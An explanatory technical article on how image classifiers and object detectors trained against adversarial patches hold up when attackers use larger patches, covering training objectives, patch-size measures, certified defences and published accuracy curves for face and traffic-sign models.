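# Robustness of patch-adversarially-trained models to patches larger than those used in training

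## What is adversarial training against patches, and what does "patch size" mean?

An adversarial patch is a visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a computer-vision model err. Physically, it can be a printed sticker. Patch adversarial training defends against such patches by repeatedly generating ones that cause errors in the current version of the model and training it to answer correctly despite them. These training patches usually cover one fixed, small fraction of the image or of an object in it. An attacker can print a larger patch, and it is not obvious how accurate the trained model would then be.

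The attacks target image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier assigns a whole picture a probability for each class on a fixed list. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Most early work on attacking these models dealt with small or invisible changes to the picture. In a common form, the ℓ∞ perturbation, the attacker may change every pixel but must keep each change within a small bound ε, such as 4 on the usual 0–255 scale.

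Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that an attack be invisible. They photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a standard classifier of the time, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed a printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Their explanation is that a classifier must give one label to an image that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick the most salient one, and an optimised patch can be far more salient than any real object.

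### The training objective

Let $x$ be a clean image, stored as an array of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel and colour channel. Let $\delta$ be an array of the same shape that holds the attacker's pixels. The mask $m$, again of the same shape, has the value 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the patched image as

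$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The first term cuts a hole in the picture and the second fills it. Inside the hole the attacker controls every pixel completely, and outside it the attacker controls nothing. Patch size, in this notation, is simply how many pixels the mask sets to 1.

Training then becomes a contest between two optimisations:

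$$\min_{w} \left\{ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{m,\delta} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta;\, w),\, y\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f(x; w),\, y\big)\right] \right\}$$

Here $f(\cdot\,; w)$ is the classifier with weights $w$, and $y$ is the true label. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true label a low probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training images. The inner maximum represents the attacker choosing the patch position and content that raise the loss most. The outer minimum represents the developer changing the weights to lower the loss on those patched images. The second term is the ordinary loss on clean images. Rao and colleagues include it by filling half of every training batch with clean images and half with patched ones, because a model trained only on patched images might do worse on clean ones.

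The inner maximum ranges over masks of only one size, so the objective rewards the model for resisting every patch of that size that the attack can find. The objective does not include larger patches, so any resistance to them is a by-product.

The formula barely changes for detectors. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training detectors against physical attacks, replaces $L$ with the detector's loss and gives each object's box a 50% chance of getting its own patch, so training again includes clean objects. It places each patch at a random point in the box, since a constant position would reveal the box's edges.

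### Two ways to make the training patch

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so each method is a recipe for finding a bad enough patch quickly. Rao and colleagues work on pictures of 32×32 pixels with a patch of 8×8, and optimise content and position together:

1. Fill the patch with random values and place it somewhere outside the central 10×10 pixels.
2. Paste it onto the image, run the classifier and compute the loss.
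3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each patch pixel (the direction in which a small change would raise the loss), keep only its sign, and move the pixel by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Try the patch two pixels further up, down, left and right. If the loss rises in any of these positions, move the patch to the worst of them for the classifier, unless it would run into the centre. Otherwise leave it where it is.
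6. Go back to the second step. After 25 rounds, keep the patch from the round with the highest loss.

Trying all four directions takes five forward passes through the network per round, compared with one for a stationary patch. A variant that tries a single random direction takes two.

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) treat the patch's position and its pixels as separate problems. Their attacker has a rectangle of fixed dimensions. They first slide a plain mid-grey rectangle across the image and pick the position where the classifier's loss is highest. They then fix that position and optimise the pixels inside the rectangle by projected gradient descent (PGD), the same routine of signed steps and clipping, for 30 or 50 iterations in their main experiments. On face images of 224×224 pixels, the grey rectangle moves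 5 pixels at a time. The loops in their algorithm make about 44 stops in each direction, so one training image needs nearly 2,000 forward passes. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once, adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the largest sums.

Both methods can miss the worst patch. Searching with a grey rectangle finds the location where covering the image does the most damage, but an optimised pattern might do more damage elsewhere. The shifting patch avoids this problem, but it moves in small steps from a random start and can get stuck in a location that isn't the worst one. A trained model can therefore still be vulnerable to patches of the size used in training.

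### Which patch, and which measure

The training patches above are image-specific: the attacker optimises a new one for each picture. They are also untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. The toaster sticker was neither. Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one pattern that works on many images, so they maximised an average:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\left[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\right]$$

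Here, $A$ pastes patch $p$ onto image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and $\hat{y}$ is the class the attacker wants. Averaging over images, locations and transformations lets the attacker print the patch once and use it anywhere. It also makes the attack harder, so the patch must be larger. Brown and colleagues note that their patches had to be much larger than an untargeted attack on a single image requires. They cite earlier work in which changing one pixel of a 32×32 image, 0.1% of its area, fooled a classifier on most images.

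A statement such as "the model withstands patches of 10%" means little unless the reader knows the kind of patch. This matters for the best-known classifier results, because Wu and colleagues trained on image-specific rectangles but measured accuracy by patch size using universal patches that covered 0 to 25% of the image.

Whether the attack is adaptive matters just as much. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do). Against a patch-trained model, this means optimising the patch on that model at the size under test. Using a patch from an undefended model, or enlarging a small patch, is a weaker test. An attack intended to be adaptive can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial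 Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them, and concluded that the attacker has to tune the method to each defence by hand.

Robust accuracy, the usual measure for classifiers, is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Rao and colleagues report its complement, robust test error, which counts an image as an error if the model misclassified it before the attack or if any of 33 attack attempts with different starting points succeeded.

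Detectors need a different metric because they can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or draw the box in the wrong place. AP50 is average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5, which means that a predicted box counts as right if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision is precision averaged over the recall levels that result from lowering the confidence cut-off. A higher AP50 is better, but an AP50 of 50% does not mean that the detector found half the people.

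Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its aim, which has to be specified. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of person detectors, counts a success when no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlaps the real person by more than 0.5. For a classifier, the aim may be any wrong label or one particular label, and the success rates for the two can differ widely when patches are small. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), a patch of 8×8 pixels changed the output of a ResNet, a common type of classifier, on 19.32% of images from the ImageNet collection but produced the attacker's chosen class on only 5.45%. At 32×32 pixels, the figures were 97.75% and 93.79%.

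### Three ways to state a size

A patch's edge length in pixels means little without the image size. If the classifiers in that last example took 224×224 images, as ImageNet classifiers commonly do, the 8×8 patch covered about 0.13% of the image. The 8×8 training patch of Rao and colleagues covers 64 of 1,024 pixels, or 6.25%, which is almost fifty times that share.

For classifiers, patch size is more useful as a share of image area, calculated by dividing patch area by image area. On 224×224-pixel face images, Wu and colleagues used 70×70 squares, which cover 9.8% of the image (4,900 of 50,176 pixels), and 100×50 rectangles, which cover 10.0%. Their 7×7 square covers 4.8% of a 32×32 traffic sign image.

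Detector studies tie the patch to the object, so that a distant person carries a smaller patch than a near one. The convention is an edge length $l = c\,d$, where $d$ is the diagonal of the box around the object and $c$ is a constant. Zhang and colleagues take $c = 0.2$ as their baseline, following a 2019 attack on person detectors by Thys and colleagues. To turn this into a share of the box, let the box have width $w$ and height $h$. Then

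$$\frac{l^2}{wh} = \frac{c^2 (w^2 + h^2)}{wh} = c^2\left(\frac{h}{w} + \frac{w}{h}\right)$$

For a standing person whose box is twice as tall as it is wide, the bracketed term equals 2.5, so the share is 0.04 × 2.5, or 10%. The share is 8% for a square box and 13.3% for a box three times as tall as it is wide. Keeping $c$ constant therefore keeps the share only roughly constant.

Area grows with the square of the edge length. Zhang and colleagues vary the edge from 1.0 to 1.5 times the baseline, which makes the area up to 2.25 times as large, whatever the shape of the box.

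| Patch | Image or box | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 pixels | 32×32 traffic sign | 4.8% |
| 8×8 pixels | 32×32 image | 6.25% |
| 70×70 pixels | 224×224 face | 9.8% |
| 0.2 diagonals | box twice as tall as wide | 10% |
| 0.3 diagonals (edge × 1.5) | box twice as tall as wide | 22.5% |

Two difficulties remain in comparing such numbers. First, a patch covers a smaller share of the image than of the box. If a person's box fills a fifth of the photograph, a patch over 10% of the box covers 2% of the photograph. Second, the nominal patch may be larger than the area that changes. Li and colleagues train with an edge of $\sqrt{2}/5$, about 0.28 diagonals. The full square would cover 20% of the tall box, but they cut it into 64 pieces and keep only the half with the largest gradients. The optimised area is therefore 10% of the box, the same as for a solid patch with an edge of 0.2 diagonals.

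A larger patch can also give the attacker more values to optimise. An 8×8 colour patch has 192 values, and a 16×16 patch has 768. Zhang and colleagues removed this effect by optimising a 300×300-pixel pattern for every patch size and changing only how large it appears on the person.

### Why training fixes a size, and why attackers need not keep to it

Adversarial training has to limit the patch size, because otherwise the worst-case patch would cover the whole image and no model weights could recover the label. Rao and colleagues keep the central 10×10 pixels free for this reason, and saw accuracy drop significantly when patches could cover them. This leaves a border 11 pixels wide, so the largest square patch that fits is 11×11, or 11.8% of the 32×32 image.

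Researchers choose the specific patch size for more mundane reasons. Rao and colleagues settled on 8×8 because larger patches did little to strengthen their attack on an ordinary model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Wu and colleagues argue that a few stickers on a stop sign look like vandalism, whereas a poster over the whole sign would alarm people. For detectors, Li and colleagues found that enlarging the training patch too far can make training collapse. Habit probably also plays a part. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still put a single square patch on the centre of each person, at a scale chosen to resemble a wearable garment, and left that scale out of the random transformations used to optimise the patch.

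An attacker doesn't have to respect any of these limits. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that the limits in most defence papers are rules of an abstract game, set without reference to any specific security concern. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or add a large border, and viewers won't mind as long as they can watch the fight. They also point out that the defender usually moves first. For patches, this means the attacker can choose a patch after the developer has picked a training size.

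Brown and colleagues had similarly argued about patches that many systems run with no person checking the inputs, and that an attacker who meets a model hardened against small changes may make a larger one. They cited classifiers of handwritten digits that adversarial training had protected against small perturbations but that still failed under larger ones. *IPG* (2025), which proposes an efficient way to generate patches for adversarial training, likewise describes attackers as using as many exploitable factors as they can. Size is among the easiest of these to exploit. With a classifier, the attacker may not even have to choose a larger patch, because a sticker of constant physical size fills more of the frame as the camera comes closer.

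A successful attack with a larger patch doesn't refute the results of a defence trained and tested only at 6.25%, but anyone who deploys the model still has to know what happens at 20%. The argument that large patches would look suspicious is also weaker than it seems. Zhang and colleagues concede that a person holding up a board much larger than their body would look odd, so they use an adversarial texture instead, an optimised pattern that covers most of an object's surface. They printed theirs on cloth and had it made into a shirt and trousers.

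## How much accuracy could any classifier keep as the patch grows?

However a classifier is trained, its accuracy against the worst possible patch can only stay the same or fall as the patch grows. How quickly it must fall is harder to determine. Part of the loss comes from the patch covering the object, and part from what the attacker draws on the patch.

### A larger patch is never weaker

Suppose an attacker may place one square patch anywhere on an image $n$ pixels wide and $n$ pixels high, and fill it with any pixel values. Let $\mathcal{A}_s(x)$ be the set of all images the attacker can make from a clean image $x$ with a patch $s$ pixels wide. For any larger width $t$ that still fits on the image,

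$$\mathcal{A}_s(x) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_t(x), \qquad s < t \le n$$

To see why, take any square of width $s$ on the image. Some square of width $t$ contains it, because near an edge the larger square can extend inwards. The attacker copies the small patch into the larger one and fills the rest with the original pixels of $x$. The resulting image is identical to the one with the small patch, so the classifier's output is the same.

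Let $R(s)$ be the true worst-case robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right for every member of $\mathcal{A}_s(x)$. A larger set gives the attacker more options, so $R(t) \le R(s)$. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) use the same nesting argument in *PatchGuard* when they note that an image robust to a patch over 3% of its pixels is also robust to one over 1%.

One classifier's robust accuracy can fall to zero at a patch size where another classifier would still label every image correctly. Imagine a task with only two 32×32 images, one all black and one all white, and a classifier that labels an image white if more than half of its 1,024 pixels are white. A 22×22 patch can change only 484 pixels, too few to alter either label, so robust accuracy is 100%. A 23×23 patch can change 529 pixels, which is enough to flip both labels and reduce robust accuracy to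 0%. A classifier that uses the majority color of the four corner pixels would label both images correctly for patches up to 31×31, because a square narrower than the image can cover at most one corner.

Some losses are unavoidable for any classifier. For example, two photographs of speed-limit signs might be identical except for one digit, 8 pixels high and 6 wide. A 6×6 patch can't cover the whole digit, but an attacker can use one to paste the top half of the second sign's digit onto the first sign, or the bottom half of the first sign's digit onto the second. Both attacks produce the same image, so the classifier's answer must be wrong for at least one of the signs. The same holds for any two images with different labels that differ only in an area two patches could together cover. Real test photographs rarely come in such pairs, so this argument doesn't give a useful upper bound on accuracy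 for a collection like ImageNet.

### Where nesting fails

The proof requires an attacker who can copy the original pixels around the small patch. A universal patch can't do this, because it puts the same pattern on every image and those pixels differ between images. A larger universal patch will usually do more damage, but no theorem rules out its doing less. Wu and colleagues used universal patches to measure accuracy at each patch size, so nesting doesn't guarantee that their accuracies never rise as the patch grows.

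Nesting also requires that the attacker can place the larger square over the small one's location. Rao and colleagues don't let patches cover the centre of the image, so nesting holds only up to 11×11, the largest patch that fits in the border.

Patches also cannot be ranked by area alone. The 100×50 rectangle that Wu and colleagues used covers slightly more than their 70×70 square, but neither contains the other. Shape can matter too. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) tested a defence on 500 ImageNet images. It was provably correct on 68.2% of them against any square covering 1% of the pixels, but on 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of at most that area.

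$R(s)$ describes the best possible attack, but researchers only measure the best attack they find. If attackers may choose patches freely for each image and measured accuracy still rises with patch size, the attack at the larger size was too weak, because it could have matched the result at the smaller size by reusing the smaller patch.

### Critical patch size

Nesting gives each image a single threshold. Define the critical patch size $c(x)$ as the smallest width at which some patch makes the classifier err on $x$, and set it to zero if the classifier already errs on the clean image. Below that width no patch works. At that width and every larger one, some patch does. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of images whose critical size exceeds the patch:

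$$R(s) = \frac{\#\{i : c(x_i) > s\}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of test images. The drop in accuracy between two widths is simply the share of images whose critical size lies above the smaller width and no higher than the larger one. A sudden collapse means that the critical sizes are bunched together, and a gradual decline means that they are spread out.

In an invented example, classifiers A and B are each tested on ten images. The critical sizes for A are 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11 and 12 pixels. For B they are 4, 6, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 19, 23 and 28 pixels.

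| Patch width | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 0% | 50% |
| 16 | 0% | 30% |
| 20 | 0% | 20% |

Anyone who tested only at 8 pixels would choose A, and an attacker with a 12-pixel patch would defeat it on every image.

Patch adversarial training could plausibly produce either pattern. Once an image withstands every patch of the training size, raising its critical size further does little to improve the training objective, so the critical sizes would bunch just above the training size. But a model that learns to use evidence from the whole picture might become more robust than the training required, and by different amounts on different images. Determining which happens requires measuring the curves of patch-trained classifiers.

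Images differ a great deal in how hard they are to protect. When Xiang and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs by the size of the main object, their PatchCleanser defence was generally provably correct more often when the object was larger. A patch over 2% of the image can hide a small object completely. Results also varied by class, with correct answers guaranteed for every test image of a hamster but only 4% of those in the class "screen". These results are lower bounds for one defence, but they make it unlikely that critical sizes would cluster naturally across varied photographs.

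### Covering the object and misleading the model

A patch over a dog's head hides evidence that the picture shows a dog, even if the patch is plain grey. An optimised patch can also add strong false evidence for another class. Occlusion and false evidence need different remedies, and a fall in robust accuracy doesn't show how much each contributed.

A neutral patch of the same size serves as a control. Let $O(s)$ be the accuracy when the tester covers a square of width $s$ with grey or random pixels. The total loss then splits into two parts:

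$$R(0) - R(s) = \underbrace{R(0) - O(s)}_{\text{occlusion}} + \underbrace{O(s) - R(s)}_{\text{adversarial content}}$$

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on clean images, 84% with grey patches and 30% under attack. Occlusion accounts for 6 of the 60 points lost, and the content of the patch accounts for the other 54. If accuracy with grey patches had been 40%, occlusion would account for 50 points, and a better defence against deceptive patterns could recover at most 10.

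An attacker who searches for the best location will often cover the object, whereas a grey control patch placed at random may cover only sky. The tester should therefore put the grey patch where the attacker put the optimised one, or search for the position where grey does most harm, as Wu and colleagues do when they choose where to attack. Trying more than one filling also helps, because flat grey or random noise may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the information it hides. No published curve of accuracy against patch size for a patch-trained classifier appears to include such a control.

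Indirect evidence suggests that small patches do most of their damage through their content rather than by hiding part of the image. *PatchGuard* reports that an optimised patch over 3% of the pixels made an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify 99.1% of the images in ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also reports the effect of missing information alone on BagNet-17, a network that judges many 17×17-pixel regions separately and then adds up the evidence. Deleting an 8×8 block from the network's 26×26 grid of regional results, 9.5% of the grid, reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 95.7% on average over all positions. The share of images misclassified for at least one position of the block was 8.5%, compared with 4.1% when nothing was deleted. The networks differ, and deleting regional results isn't quite the same as covering pixels, but the gap between 8.5% and 99.1% is far too wide for occlusion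 to explain most of the damage.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) describes the same contrast in earlier research on vision transformers, classifiers that split an image into blocks and combine information across them. That research found these models robust to occlusion but vulnerable to adversarial patches.

The control covers only one model, and another might lose less accuracy from the same grey square. Xiang and colleagues trained some of their classifiers on images with two large squares blanked out at random. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised the share of images that PatchCleanser could guarantee to classify correctly despite a 5×5 patch from 39.4% to 78.8%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, the share rose only from 59.4% to 62.1%.

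### What defences keep when they know the size

Certified defences give the best available evidence of how much accuracy a classifier can keep. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof shows that no patch of a stated size can change the classifier's correct prediction. It is a lower bound on $R(s)$ that holds against any future attack. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading certified defences into two main groups, those that mask out pixels and those that classify small regions and count votes.

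PatchCleanser masks pixels and works with any classifier. Its designers first assume a maximum patch size and prepare a set of masks, by default 36, so that at least one mask will cover the whole patch wherever it is. The defence then proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each image whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second mask.
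3. If all the answers for one of these doubly masked sets agree with the answer under its first mask, return it.
4. If no set agrees, return the majority answer from the first round.

The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. At least one first mask covers the whole patch, and the classifier then gives the correct label whichever second mask is added. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and the classifier will give the correct label, so the second masks can't all lead to the same wrong label.

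The masks must be larger than the patch because there are gaps between the 36 mask positions. For an image of width $n$ and an assumed patch of width $s$, the distance between masks is $d = \lceil (n - s + 1)/6 \rceil$ and each mask is $s + d - 1$ pixels wide. For a 224×224 image, these formulas give the mask sizes below, shown with the certified accuracies that Xiang and colleagues report for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

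| Assumed patch | Share of image | Width of each mask | Most that two masks hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

Accuracy declines gradually as the patch grows. Even when the patch covers a quarter of the picture, the classifier keeps at least a fifth of its correct answers among 1,000 possible classes. If a patch-trained model on similar images fell to zero at this size, the loss would not have been inevitable. Part of PatchCleanser's decline also comes from its method. To certify an image against a 112×112 patch, the classifier has to recognise the object with up to 65% of the picture hidden, whereas the patch hides only 25%.

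Accuracy on clean images also suggests that a large hole leaves most ImageNet photographs recognisable. PatchCleanser always bases its answer on masked images, and with the 112-pixel setting each mask hides about a third of the image. Clean accuracy was still above 80%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer, although combining 36 mask positions is a more forgiving test than using one randomly placed hole. At an assumed patch size of 192×192, clean accuracy was 0.1%, no better than guessing.

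Xiang and colleagues set the masks again for each patch size, so the table doesn't show one fixed system facing larger and larger patches. A system set for 64 pixels also certifies 46.1% against a 32-pixel patch, because the condition for the proof depends only on the masks. That is 16 points less than a system set for 32 pixels achieves, so overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy. Underestimating it removes the guarantee altogether. For example, no mask set for a 32-pixel patch can cover a patch wider than 64 pixels. The researchers acknowledge that underestimating the size undermines robustness.

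PatchGuard depends on the assumed patch size in a similar way, although it removes evidence inside the network. Each of its regional results depends on a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited block of them. For each class, the defence deletes the block with the strongest evidence for that class, using a block size based on the assumed patch size, and then compares the classes using what remains. On ImageNette, Xiang and colleagues certify 89.0%, 86.7% and 83.0% of images against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image when they match the block to the patch, and 87.1%, 85.3% and 83.0% when they set the block for 3% throughout. They give no figures for patches larger than the setting allows.

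Small, low-resolution images are harder to defend. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard's best certified accuracy fell from 57.7% against a 5×5 patch to 41.8% against an 8×8 patch, the size Rao and colleagues used in training.

A system that may refuse to answer has an easier task. Huang and colleagues' PatchCensor certifies that it will either give the correct label or raise an alarm. It can certify this for 67.1% of ImageNet images when the patch covers 2% of the image, and that share also falls as patches grow.

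### A certificate that collapses by construction

De-randomised smoothing classifies by counting votes, and it shows how a curve can reach zero because of the arithmetic of a proof. In the version that worked best in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the classifier sees only a vertical band of the image, with the rest blanked out. It classifies one band for every starting column, wrapping round at the edge, and the class with the most votes wins. The network may also abstain on a band or vote for several classes.

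Let the image be $n$ pixels wide, the band $b$ and the patch $s$. The patch overlaps exactly $s + b - 1$ bands, wherever it is. In each of them the attacker might remove a vote for the correct class and add one for a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The proof therefore requires

$$\text{lead} \ge 2(s + b - 1)$$

plus one vote if the rival would win a tie. No class can lead by more than $n$ votes, so no certificate is possible for any image once

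$$s > \frac{n}{2} - b + 1$$

On CIFAR-10, with $n = 32$ and $b = 4$, certifying a prediction against a 5×5 patch requires a lead of 16 votes out of 32. A 9×9 patch requires 24, and a 13×13 patch requires all 32. At 14×14, or 19% of the image, certified accuracy is zero even if every band votes correctly. Narrower bands allow certificates against larger patches, but no band width allows one against a patch wider than half the image.

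For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi use bands 25 pixels wide and certify 13.9% of images against a 42×42 patch. Bands of this width can certify against patches up to 88 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image and 125 pixels wide on a 299-pixel image. When Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with earlier defences, the certified accuracy of de-randomised smoothing was zero for a 96-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image. This follows from the formula, since 96 pixels exceeds the 88-pixel limit. In the PatchGuard experiments the smoothing model took 299-pixel images, but a 96-pixel patch scaled to that size would be about 128 pixels wide, just over the 125-pixel limit, so better training could not have raised the result.

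This defence is a partial exception to the rule that certified defences need a separate setting for each patch size. Levine and Feizi found that the best band width on CIFAR-10 did not seem to depend on patch size, so one trained model can certify predictions against patches of many sizes, though the required lead still depends on the size. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that such guarantees rest on assumptions about patch size and placement that don't always hold in practice.

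A classifier with a certified accuracy of zero can still get some images right under attack. The required lead is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because the proof assumes that the attacker can turn every overlapped vote from right to wrong, when some may already be wrong. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this in *PatchGuard* with a row of eleven votes in which every third vote is wrong, leaving eight right and three wrong. The proof assumes that an attacker who controls any three neighbouring votes can reduce the lead by six. The lead is five, so the image gets no certificate. But any three neighbours include one vote that is already wrong, so the attacker can flip only two, and the correct class still wins by six votes to five.

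Tests with real attacks show the same gap. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 63.6%. A moderate attack left its accuracy at 77.2%, and a stronger one, with twice as many steps and ten patch positions instead of one, reduced it to 69.9%. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore between 63.6% and 69.9%. Patch adversarial training provides no certificate, so attacking a patch-trained model gives only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

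## Do patch-trained classifiers lose accuracy gradually or suddenly?

Published measurements show both gradual and sudden losses. The fullest set comes from a 2019 paper by Wu and colleagues. Their patch-trained face classifiers kept at least 87% accuracy against patches up to 1.5 times the training area, but fell below 45% at 2.5 times. Their traffic-sign classifiers lost accuracy steadily and still labelled about half or more of the signs correctly at five times the training area.

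Wu and colleagues trained on image-specific rectangles, but both tests used a universal square patch aimed at one target class. They placed the patch at a random position and angle, and tested sizes of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25% of the image. They excluded images of the target class.

### Faces

The face classifiers distinguish ten people in photographs of 224×224 pixels. Wu and colleagues trained four models, one for each combination of training rectangle (100×50 or 70×70 pixels, both about 10% of the image) and position search (exhaustive or gradient-based). All four used 50 optimisation steps per training patch. The multiples in the table are the test area divided by the training area.

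| Model | 0% | 5% (0.5×) | 10% (1×) | 15% (1.5×) | 20% (2×) | 25% (2.5×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| 100×50, exhaustive | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| 100×50, gradient | 99.5% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 24.6% |
| 70×70, exhaustive | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |
| 70×70, gradient | 98.8% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 31.3% |

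At the training size, all four patch-trained models are within 3 points of their clean accuracy, while the undefended model has already lost more than half of its accuracy. With larger patches, the trained models fail at different sizes. The 100×50 gradient model starts to lose accuracy at 15% and drops about 30 points in each of the next two steps. The 70×70 exhaustive model loses 33 points between 15 and 20% but ends with the highest accuracy. The other two lose most of their accuracy in the last step. The 70×70 gradient model loses 61 points in that step, although the patch's edge grows only from about 100 to 112 pixels.

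The four models differ less than their accuracies at the 20% patch size suggest. All four drop below 50% accuracy between 20% and 25% of the image, and linear interpolation puts the crossing at 21 to 24%, compared with about 9% for the undefended model. When accuracy falls 60 points as the patch grows by 5% of the image, shifting the curve by only 2% of the image changes accuracy by 24 points. Chance variation in the training or the attack might produce a shift of that size, and Wu and colleagues report one figure per test with no measure of spread.

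Neither the shape of the training rectangle nor the search method alone explains the order. At 20%, exhaustive search scored 24 points higher than gradient search with the 100×50 rectangle but 29 points lower with the 70×70 square.

In the main text, Wu and colleagues describe their method as "highly robust" even when the patch covers 20% of the image. That is reasonable for the models that scored 81.2% and 92.2% at that size, but generous for the ones that scored 57.5% and 63.2%. Accuracy collapses at the next size, 25%, where the best score is 44.1%. The paper reports the 25% results in an appendix.

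Accuracy barely changed for three of the four models as patches grew from the training size to 15%, which suggests that these models' critical patch sizes do not cluster just above the training size. However, the tests used universal patches, which are weaker than image-specific ones. Image-specific patches might cause accuracy to collapse at a smaller size.

### Traffic signs

The sign classifiers are small networks, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, that sort 32×32-pixel images into 16 types of sign. The training rectangles measured 10×5 or 7×7 pixels, about 5% of the image. Wu and colleagues report eight trained models because they also varied the number of optimisation steps per training patch.

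| Model | 0% | 5% (1×) | 10% (2×) | 15% (3×) | 20% (4×) | 25% (5×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| 10×5, exhaustive, 30 steps | 94.0% | 91.5% | 86.7% | 76.4% | 68.1% | 55.6% |
| 10×5, gradient, 30 steps | 93.8% | 86.7% | 80.6% | 75.0% | 64.9% | 54.4% |
| 7×7, exhaustive, 30 steps | 92.3% | 89.0% | 82.9% | 78.4% | 66.9% | 55.9% |
| 7×7, gradient, 30 steps | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% |
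| 10×5, exhaustive, 50 steps | 96.4% | 93.9% | 90.4% | 80.7% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| 10×5, gradient, 50 steps | 93.5% | 90.3% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 69.9% | 49.7% |
| 7×7, exhaustive, 50 steps | 87.1% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 52.5% |
| 7×7, gradient, 50 steps | 94.7% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 78.9% | 70.2% | 58.5% |

These models lose accuracy gradually. The largest loss in any single step is 20 points, whereas every face model loses about 33 points or more in at least one step. The eight models also end within 9 points of each other, so the details of training matter less here than they seem to for faces.

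The sign models also keep more of the benefit of training as patches grow. The 7×7 gradient model with 30 steps is 15 points ahead of the undefended model at 5%, 41 points ahead at 15% and still 36 points ahead at 25%. For the 100×50 exhaustive face model, the lead shrinks from 78 points at 15% to 18 points at 25%. However, patch training lowered the sign models' clean accuracy by 2 to 11 points, while the face models lost almost none.

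The decline gets steeper. The 7×7 gradient model with 30 steps loses 2.3, 6.6, 9.5 and then 13.6 points as the patch covers each further 5% of the image. The tests stop at 25%, so accuracy could still collapse at 30 or 35%. Even so, this curve differs from the face curves, most of which stay nearly flat before they fall.

At twice the training area, the face models score 57.5–92.2% and the sign models 76.0–90.4%. The face models fall to 24–44% at 2.5 times the training area, while the sign models still score 71–82% at three times. A developer therefore can't use a fixed multiple of the training area as a safety margin. A limit of twice the training area would be roughly right for signs but wrong for two of the four face models.

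### Why the two curves differ

The experiments differ in image resolution, what a patch hides, the number of classes, the effort put into the attack, the networks used and the training sizes. Wu and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time, but their results count against some explanations.

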